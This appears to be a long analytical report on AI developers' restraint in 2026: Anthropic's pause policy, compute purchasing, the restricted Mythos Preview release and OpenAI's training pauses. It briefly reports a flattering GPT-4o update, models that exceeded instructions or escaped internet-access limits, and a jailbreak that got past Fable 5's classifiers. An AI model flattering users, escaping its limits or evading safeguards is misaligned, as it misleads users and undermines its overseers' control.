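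Even a pause by many companies might achieve little, depending on what it covered. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano argued that a long, enforced, worldwide pause could reduce the risk significantly, but that the effects of stopping only large training runs in the West were more ambiguous. Companies could keep buying chips during such a pause, then train much larger models when it ended.

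The argument against pausing alone therefore justifies dropping an unconditional promise to wait for years, but not being first across a dangerous threshold or refusing a delay of a few weeks. If every developer accepts the argument, though, none of them will pause, even those that would have preferred to, and only an arrangement that covers them all can prevent this.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

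On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not ask their employers to stop first, so it fits Anthropic's position, but it also showed directors that many of the employees they feared losing would accept a slower pace.

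Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. According to a passage that Gyges quotes, the only step Anthropic took immediately was to admit embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because Anthropic could dismiss the evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

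Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed legislation for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

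The waiting period would lengthen the interval between major models from about 110 days, the figure Gomez and colleagues cited, to between 170 and 200 days if every model triggered the full wait and no one worked on its successor during it. The real effect would be smaller, because few models would count as much stronger and people could keep working without the new one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not require the company to observe such a wait before Congress requires one.

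David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Rich companies can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and a rule that slows everyone helps preserve the current ranking, in which Anthropic is near the top. But the waiting period would hold back the leader most, since the leader is usually the first to have a much stronger model to use. A power to block training could also stop Anthropic. The plan would probably protect large developers from newcomers while limiting what they can do to each other, so Sacks' charge is partly right, but it is not a reason to think the safety concerns are insincere.

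Anthropic dropped its promise in February because it believed rivals would not cooperate, but by September the leaders of three rivals had said they wanted a slower pace. They gave up nothing by saying so, and each can still wait for the others to act. Still, their support suggests that an agreement among the leading American developers is more achievable than Karnofsky thought when he wrote that companies close behind would welcome a rival's pause. Chinese developers would remain outside any American law, which is why the employees asked for an international effort.

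As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's October prospectus, published between Amodei's two proposals, stated the same position as the rewritten policy on whether to slow down alone. People buying shares the following month could reasonably conclude that a long pause was unlikely to cost them money unless a law imposed it on Anthropic's competitors too.

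## Buying computing power to match cautious revenue forecasts

In 2025 Anthropic's leaders also held back on scaling because they feared ordering more compute than the company could pay for. They reserved less than they might have been able to sell. Like the promise to pause, this was a capacity-matched commitment, but it was informal and tied scaling to revenue instead of safeguards.

### Why the order comes before the revenue

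A data center takes one to two years to build or reserve, so a company that wants capacity in 2027 has to decide how much to order in 2025 or 2026, before it knows how good its models will be or how many customers will want them. It has to turn customers away if it orders too little, and it owes money it hasn't earned if it orders too much. Dario Amodei calls the range of possible outcomes the "cone of uncertainty". Capacity that arrives too early also loses value because faster chips soon replace it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO*.

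Suppliers spend heavily on construction before they are paid, so they want long contracts with minimum payments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the terms of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus on the terms of its first agreements with Anthropic.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
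| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If it uses less, it pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX (agreements of May 2026) | $1.25 billion a month, less at first | To May 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

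Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $34 billion a year, or $2.8 billion a month, if spread evenly over their terms. Anthropic would owe this money even during a pause.

The more compute a company orders, the more it has to sell. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned slightly more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To keep that ratio, it must add about $20 billion in annual sales for every $10 billion it adds to annual compute spending, starting when the supplier delivers the machines. That makes it hard to delay releasing a model that could produce those sales.

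### The tenth-percentile rule

At The New York Times' DealBook Summit on December 3, 2025, Amodei said he did not know whether Anthropic's revenue the following year would be $20 billion or $50 billion, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* quotes him as saying that Anthropic therefore tried to buy only as much compute as it could pay for "even in the 10th percentile" scenario. The tenth percentile is the level that revenue has only a 10% chance of falling below.

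Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, expects revenue of about $35 billion next year but sees a 10% chance that it will be below $20 billion. Its costs other than compute are $5 billion. Under Amodei's rule, Halden can order $15 billion of compute, because revenue of $20 billion would just cover its total costs. If it planned for the most likely outcome instead, it would order $30 billion of compute.

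Suppose revenue is only $20 billion, and the safety team asks for the eight-week delay that will cost $600 million in sales. If Halden followed the rule, it has to cover that $600 million. If it planned for $35 billion in revenue, it was already losing $15 billion and now needs $15.6 billion from investors, who can make an early launch a condition of funding. But if revenue could have reached $35 billion, following the rule might have left Halden with too few machines to earn it.

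The higher a company's profit margin, the further its sales can fall before it can't pay its bills. A company that spends 40 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue can withstand a much larger drop than one that spends 80 cents. Amodei argued that Anthropic was safer than companies that sell mostly to consumers, because businesses are steadier customers and bring better margins. But many of those businesses can leave at short notice, which weakens the claim that they are steadier.

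Even if the forecasts are accurate, the rule leaves a one-in-ten chance that revenue will fall below the level Anthropic planned for, and Amodei acknowledged that "there's always a tail risk". The company makes its own forecasts, so more optimistic executives could order more computing power without changing the rule. No publicly known policy binds Anthropic to the rule, and neither the board nor the trust is known to enforce it.

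### What a wrong forecast would cost

In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he wasn't buying far more computing power. Amodei had a hunch that within a year or two AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and Patel thought anyone who believed that should want as much computing power as possible.

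Amodei replied that he was much less certain about when the revenue would arrive, which might be one, two, or conceivably five years after the technology was ready. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. In theory, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion in total.

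The illustrative table below compares that order with three possible revenue paths. The last column assumes that growth continues smoothly through 2028 and ignores every cost except compute.

| Growth from $10 billion | Annual revenue pace, end of 2026 | Annual revenue pace, end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion a year, end of 2027 | Total shortfall during 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
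| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion | About $380 billion |
| Tenfold a year, starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion | About $610 billion |

With a one-year delay, revenue still reaches $1 trillion by the end of 2028, but the company fails unless someone lends it about $610 billion in the meantime. Amodei said that the company would go bankrupt even with $800 billion in revenue, and that "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent it.

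Patel objected that a rival that spent $1 trillion a year on computing power would have an advantage over a company that spent $300 billion. Amodei agreed that there was some advantage, but thought the rival might go bankrupt before it benefited. He also expected diminishing returns from spending more on training. These are good reasons for a company to protect itself, but they wouldn't stop it from buying more if the revenue were certain.

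Amodei used another example to show how a wrong forecast also changes how much research a company does. In it, a company buys $100 billion of compute for a year. It expects to use half to serve customers, who would pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers buy only $90 billion of services, serving them takes $30 billion of compute at the same ratio of revenue to compute. The company loses $10 billion but has $70 billion of compute left for research. If customers buy $210 billion of services, the company makes a profit of $110 billion but has only $30 billion of compute left for research.

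Ordering too much computing power can therefore make restraint harder for two reasons. The company is short of money and needs new products to sell, and it has more spare machines than planned to train them on.

### The shortages of 2026

Anthropic's forecast was much too low. Amodei told a developer conference in May that the company had planned for anything from slight growth to tenfold growth in a year. Revenue and usage instead grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. At that rate, they roughly tripled in three months. Tenfold annual growth would have multiplied them by about 1.8, so by the end of March demand was about two thirds higher than under Anthropic's most optimistic plan.

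Anthropic had already begun rationing. On March 26 it reduced how much people could use Claude in a five-hour session during busy weekday hours. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reported that this affected about 7% of users. Weekly limits stayed the same, and an employee advised people to run heavy background jobs at quieter times. The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026) reported that Anthropic had offered days earlier to double the limits outside those hours.

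In May Anthropic began renting data centers from SpaceX, xAI's owner. The first agreements would cost at most $45 billion over three years. Forlini reports that further deals signed by October raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic had avoided one financial risk, but it now depended partly on a competitor that could withdraw some of the capacity on 90 days' notice.

Capacity rented at short notice cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill. The amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, describes such capacity as costing "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, but doesn't give the difference. If it cost 50% more, ordering the same machines earlier would have saved Anthropic about $1.7 billion and turned its $567 million operating loss into a profit of about $1.1 billion. A $2.0 billion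 non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss.

The shortages appear to have restricted customers more than research. By Kahn's figures, serving customers took no more than about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The company may have been unable to move machines quickly from training to serving, but it evidently didn't give up most of its research to keep customers happy. Its cautious order therefore slowed the development of new models less than one might infer from complaints about usage limits.

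Revenue growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to about 4.6-fold a year and slower than the fivefold growth in Amodei's example. A company that had ordered compute for 80-fold growth based on the first quarter would have been in serious trouble by September. Yet one more quarter of 47% growth would bring Anthropic's revenue pace to about $100 billion, the end-of-2026 figure in Amodei's tenfold case. His caution probably reduced the company's sales in 2026, even though it was reasonable when he had to place the orders.

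### From caution to $900 billion

As revenue rose, Anthropic ordered much more computing power. Its October prospectus left the total blank, as *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out, so readers added up the contracts themselves. Forlini counted up to $567 billion, Kahn up to $750 billion including leases, and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. All three counts were lower than the $895.4 billion total Anthropic gave in its November 2 amendment, which included contracts signed after September. Eight days later, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion in another amendment.

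About half of this, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has also arranged to use more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Sean says this arrangement is not in the table of obligations.

Outsiders can't see Anthropic's forecasts, but they can roughly test whether it still follows the tenth-percentile rule. If its revenue stayed at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion and owe about $452 billion for compute, a gap of about $163 billion. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit. Adding the $81.3 billion from its stock listing brings the total to $228 billion, which is more than the gap.

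Anthropic could therefore cover the gap and have about $65 billion left for salaries and all other costs over more than four years. That probably wouldn't be enough, because those costs were over $20 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, excluding the charge for donations. But the company could go several years without growth before it ran out of money. It would have much less time if revenue fell sharply or if it also had to pay for the additional Google chips. Whether the orders satisfy Amodei's rule depends on how likely he thinks a sharp fall in revenue is.

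The test also shows that much of Anthropic's protection in late 2026 comes from investors' money, whereas in 2025 the company relied on ordering less computing power than it expected to need. The investors bought shares because they expect fast growth. If that growth stops, Anthropic can pay its suppliers for a while, but it will find it much harder to raise more money.

### OpenAI's larger orders

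At the DealBook Summit, Amodei criticized unnamed competitors for "YOLOing", or gambling everything on an optimistic forecast. He refused to say whether he meant OpenAI, but the interviewer had just asked about its spending. He also described deals in which a chip supplier invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. Anthropic had made some of these deals. He considered them reasonable in moderation, but thought a company could overextend itself if it made so many that it needed $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028.

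In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. The company expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue of slightly more than $20 billion. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and a target is easier to reduce than a signed contract. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Anthropic had told investors it would break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI expected to.

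Anthropic was clearly more cautious than OpenAI when Amodei made his criticism. OpenAI's commitments were then about 70 times its annualized revenue, while Anthropic's were about 13 times its own in November 2026. Anthropic remained more cautious relative to its revenue, but it was ordering computing power on a similar scale. The $451.6 billion it must pay by the end of 2030 is already three quarters of OpenAI's February target.

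OpenAI's larger orders did not protect it from shortages. In September 2026 it stopped accepting new sign-ups for its $200-a-month plan for its heaviest users, most likely because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Computing power ordered for 2028 can't serve a surge of customers in 2026. Suppliers can also deliver late, which Microsoft's contract with Anthropic allows for.

OpenAI presumably lost some sales because of the halt, as Anthropic did because of its usage limits. Neither the halt nor the limits are good evidence of restraint, because both companies were trying to get more capacity and would have sold more if they had it.

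### Solvency and safety

The argument for cautious buying as a form of restraint is that keeping fixed payments modest makes it easier to refuse a risky launch later, just as a cash reserve does. It requires no special shares or committees. Executives also have a selfish reason to be careful, which makes the restraint more dependable than a promise that only costs them money.

The purpose of the rule was to keep Anthropic solvent, and any effect on safety was a side benefit. Amodei did not present it as a way to slow the development of AI. He told Patel that by responsible spending he meant the care with which Anthropic had thought about the amount, not the "absolute amount" itself. Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors, he said, but still "a hell of a lot."

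Because the limit depends on revenue, it loosens whenever revenue rises. If Halden's worst plausible forecast rises from $20 billion to $200 billion, the company can order more than ten times as much compute, even if its safeguards haven't improved. More capable models also tend to bring in more revenue, so the limit may loosen fastest when the danger is growing.

Anthropic's amended prospectus added $895.4 billion of commitments and a warning that the company "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Under the tenth-percentile rule, the warning is a reason to order less computing power only if it makes revenue less certain. Faster research would probably lead Anthropic's leaders to expect more revenue and therefore order more computing power.

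One company's caution also has little effect on the industry. Anthropic has described the market for compute as "intensely competitive", according to Forlini, so if one developer declines capacity, the supplier can usually sell it to another. Amodei estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly triple the amount each year. Anthropic's modest orders in 2025 probably left more machines for its rivals, and it later had to rent machines from one of them at a high price.

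A board that wanted to preserve its ability to pause would look at the terms of the computing contracts as well as their size. Capacity that a company can give up on 90 days' notice costs more, but the company can stop paying for it three months into a pause. Contracts with minimum payments until 2036 cost less per machine, but the payments continue throughout a pause. Anthropic bought much of its capacity on short terms in 2026 because it had run out. As its multi-year contracts replace the short ones, it will save money, but pausing will become more expensive.

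## Anthropic limits the release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because attackers could use it to break into much of the world's software. The finished model was better than anything Anthropic sold, and the company was rationing Claude at the time because it lacked computing power. Nine weeks later, it released a public model of the same class with safeguards.

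### Project Glasswing

Attackers break into software by finding a flaw, called a vulnerability, and writing code that takes advantage of it, called an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

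Defenders have to find the same flaws as attackers to fix them, so Anthropic gave the model to organizations whose software many others rely on, through a program called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations also got access. They could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and agreed to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote.

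Anthropic hoped to give defenders a head start, since it expected other developers to have similar models soon. It also needed time to build safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests, and planned to try them first on a less capable model. The announcement gave no date for a wider release and did not specify a test that the safeguards would have to pass.

By April 7, some partners had been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company published this discussion too late. If so, selected companies were using the model before the public could read about its risks.

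### How the public got a version

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners, but it has additional classifiers that screen requests. When these detect a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Someone who asks for help breaking into a bank gets Opus 4.8, and so may a student looking for flaws in their own website. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers.

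Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the safeguards. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

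Even so, Anthropic had moved quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It accepted that the classifiers would block many harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, which it said did real harm to its relations with customers. If the classifiers work, this was a sensible way to launch early, because the hurry mostly inconveniences customers with harmless questions.

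Anthropic has kept its limits on hacking longer than its limits on access to the model. It first released Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. In October it began moving them into a larger program with three levels of access. Security professionals must apply for access.

### Who made the decision

Anthropic has not named the person or committee that decided to withhold Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic wrote only that the large increase in capabilities "has led us to decide not to make it generally available". It added that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. No if-then commitment forced the company to wait, so its leaders used their own judgment and could have chosen to sell the model.

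The Financial Times reported that members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had encouraged the limited rollout. This is plausible, since the trustees can advise the company, but Anthropic's announcements of Project Glasswing and Fable 5 do not mention the trust, and, unlike with OpenAI's safety committee, there is no public testimony about its role. It is also unclear from the report whether the trustees changed anyone's mind or supported a plan that executives already favored.

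The trustees probably could not have imposed the decision, because their appointees did not gain a majority on the board until a week after the announcement. The decision is therefore better evidence about the judgment of Anthropic's executives than about the strength of the trust.

### What withholding the model cost

In Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Emily Chang asked Dario Amodei about people who considered the restriction good marketing. He answered, "We have suffered enormously commercially from not releasing this model". A photo caption in Egypt Independent dates an interview with him for the program to April 30. If he made the remark that day, the restriction had been in place for just over three weeks.

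Amodei gave no figure for what limiting the release cost Anthropic. According to a summary of Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said an earlier decision to cut off customers in China had cost several hundred million dollars, which was then a significant part of the company's revenue.

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, estimated from the third quarter's growth, and about $8 billion of that would have come during the nine weeks of the restriction. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone had raised revenue by 10%, Anthropic gave up roughly $800 million. The true figure may be much lower, because the company was already short of machines and would have had to take some from its other models to serve Mythos Preview.

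Anthropic could afford whatever it lost by restricting the release. It still made a profit that quarter, and its valuation rose sharply while the restriction was in place. Its leaders told Bloomberg that such a decision is very hard for a company that isn't in the lead.

Anthropic also kept using the model internally. Amodei said it had "incredibly accelerated" the company's research and its work on the next models. Anthropic held back sales but continued to scale, and its customers and rivals did not get the same help with their own research. A company that paused training would also give up that advantage.

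### Marketing and scarce machines

Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell can also advertise it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a skeptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. Project Glasswing also gave access to some of the world's largest software buyers, who would have to pay once their free use ran out.

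*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, is the best public test of that question. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found little difference between the two models, but they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

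Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Twenty-one major organizations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But they were spending far more on the search, partly because of Anthropic's free credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

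Anthropic's claim about finding flaws may therefore have been somewhat inflated, but the danger was real. A flaw is much more useful to an attacker who also has a working exploit, and Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in writing exploits. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, which would take human professionals days. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Anthropic may also have wanted publicity, but the danger alone was a good reason to restrict the model.

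A second theory is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos Preview to everyone. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* lists this as one proposed explanation and suggests that later compute deals made the release of Fable 5 possible. The timing fits, because Fable 5 came out the month after Anthropic began renting data centers from SpaceX. Even then, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and to extend that period if it had the capacity.

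But a shortage of computing power does not explain why Anthropic restricted hacking in particular. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, and they should take about the same computing power to serve. Anthropic still sold Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards, for selected partners. The shortage may have made it easier to withhold Mythos Preview from the public entirely in April, but Anthropic could have rationed a public model by price or usage limits, as it did in June.

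### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* calls this a reasonable precaution against effects nobody understood, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. With Mythos Preview, by contrast, Anthropic could point to flaws in particular programs. OpenAI also had much less to lose by holding back a model, because it wasn't yet selling its models.

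Anthropic's decision about its first Claude was closer to a commercial sacrifice. The company had a working chatbot in 2022 and, its leaders told Bloomberg, delayed its release for "a few months". OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. Anthropic was not in the lead when it chose to wait, so a company evidently does not have to be ahead to show this kind of restraint. But waiting was easier before ChatGPT because nobody knew how much a chatbot could earn.

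### The government order of June 2026

Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew both it and Mythos 5 from all customers because of a US government order, not because its leaders chose to hold back. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the export control order on June 12. The order suspended access to the two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued such an order.

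The order did not cover American users or Anthropic's other models. Anthropic switched the two models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The dispute began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. The warning led to Fable 5's removal from the market, even though investors and suppliers usually press a developer to sell more.

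David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both sides' accounts suggest that the government asked Anthropic to act before it issued the order, and that Anthropic kept the model on sale. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

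Anthropic had a serious argument for doing so. It said that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

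Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

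Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before a broad release. That promise is voluntary, but an administration official told Axios during the dispute that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government first. If the government enforces that requirement, officials as well as Anthropic's leaders will be able to keep such a model off the market.

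## OpenAI's launches under time pressure, and its pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026 and cancelled another model shortly before its planned release. It had moved much faster with GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024 after about a week of safety tests. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that some of its testers had doubts about.

### Two launches of GPT-4o

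OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the safety tests began. The testers had to fit their work into one week. One person familiar with the launch told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

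The Wall Street Journal later reported that testers had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI's published assessment rated the model a medium risk, a level at which its rules allowed release, so it isn't clear that more time would have changed the decision. But a week is very little time to find unexpected abilities. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, and one of the testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

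The executives put speed ahead of caution when they chose the date. No test had produced a warning yet, so they did not have to overrule one. A tester who found a problem that week would have had to ask the company to cancel a public event timed to precede a rival's. OpenAI's board did not form its safety committee until two weeks later.

The update of April 25, 2025 had no such deadline that is publicly known. According to OpenAI's account from that May, its engineers had started to reward the model partly for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. The new version flattered people and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's standard tests showed no problem, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery. It released the update, began withdrawing it three days later and admitted that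 the release had been "the wrong call".

This time OpenAI had a warning before it decided, and gave it less weight than the favorable numbers. Some of those numbers measured whether users liked the model, which is close to measuring whether it would sell, and a flattering model would probably do well on such a test. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block future launches, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and users reacted well.

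### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI published its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and revised them ten days before the flattering update. The 2025 version covers three dangerous abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. A model rated High could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create new ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

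In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior employees, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to go ahead, and the board can reverse that decision.

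The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, releases a model that will help anyone make a pathogen. OpenAI could argue that its own filters, which block 99% of such requests, now need to block only 90%, because anyone they stop can use Halden's model instead. This argument has some force for misuse by customers, but none for a model that breaks out of OpenAI's own systems, because Halden's carelessness wouldn't make the victims any better off. The clause is also narrower than the conditions in Anthropic's current policy, which can let Anthropic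 proceed without waiting when a rival is merely close to having an equivalent model.

When OpenAI released its first Critical model in September 2026, it said the model's safeguards met the framework's ordinary standard, rather than relying on the clause.

### The first pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Both of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which its models had gone beyond their instructions or escaped limits on their internet access.

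| Decision | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First training pause, made public August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Other research and customer products | After two weeks, with stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Limits on Astra, August 7 | Internal work that fell short of new security controls | Work that met them | Case by case, as teams moved work to secure environments |
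| Largest planned training run, on hold in August | The run itself | Smaller training runs and tests | Restarted August 28 under new safety and security requirements |
| Second training pause, September 25 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models | Sales of models already released | October 1, with no internet access during frontier training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | A release planned for October | Sales of the GPT-6 models | Release cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra was available by late November |

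The first pause came after the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Models often run code and use other tools at this stage, so they can do more damage than a model that only writes text. OpenAI made the pause public on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after the pause had ended.

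By then OpenAI had another reason to slow down. On August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted before it had proof that its model was that dangerous.

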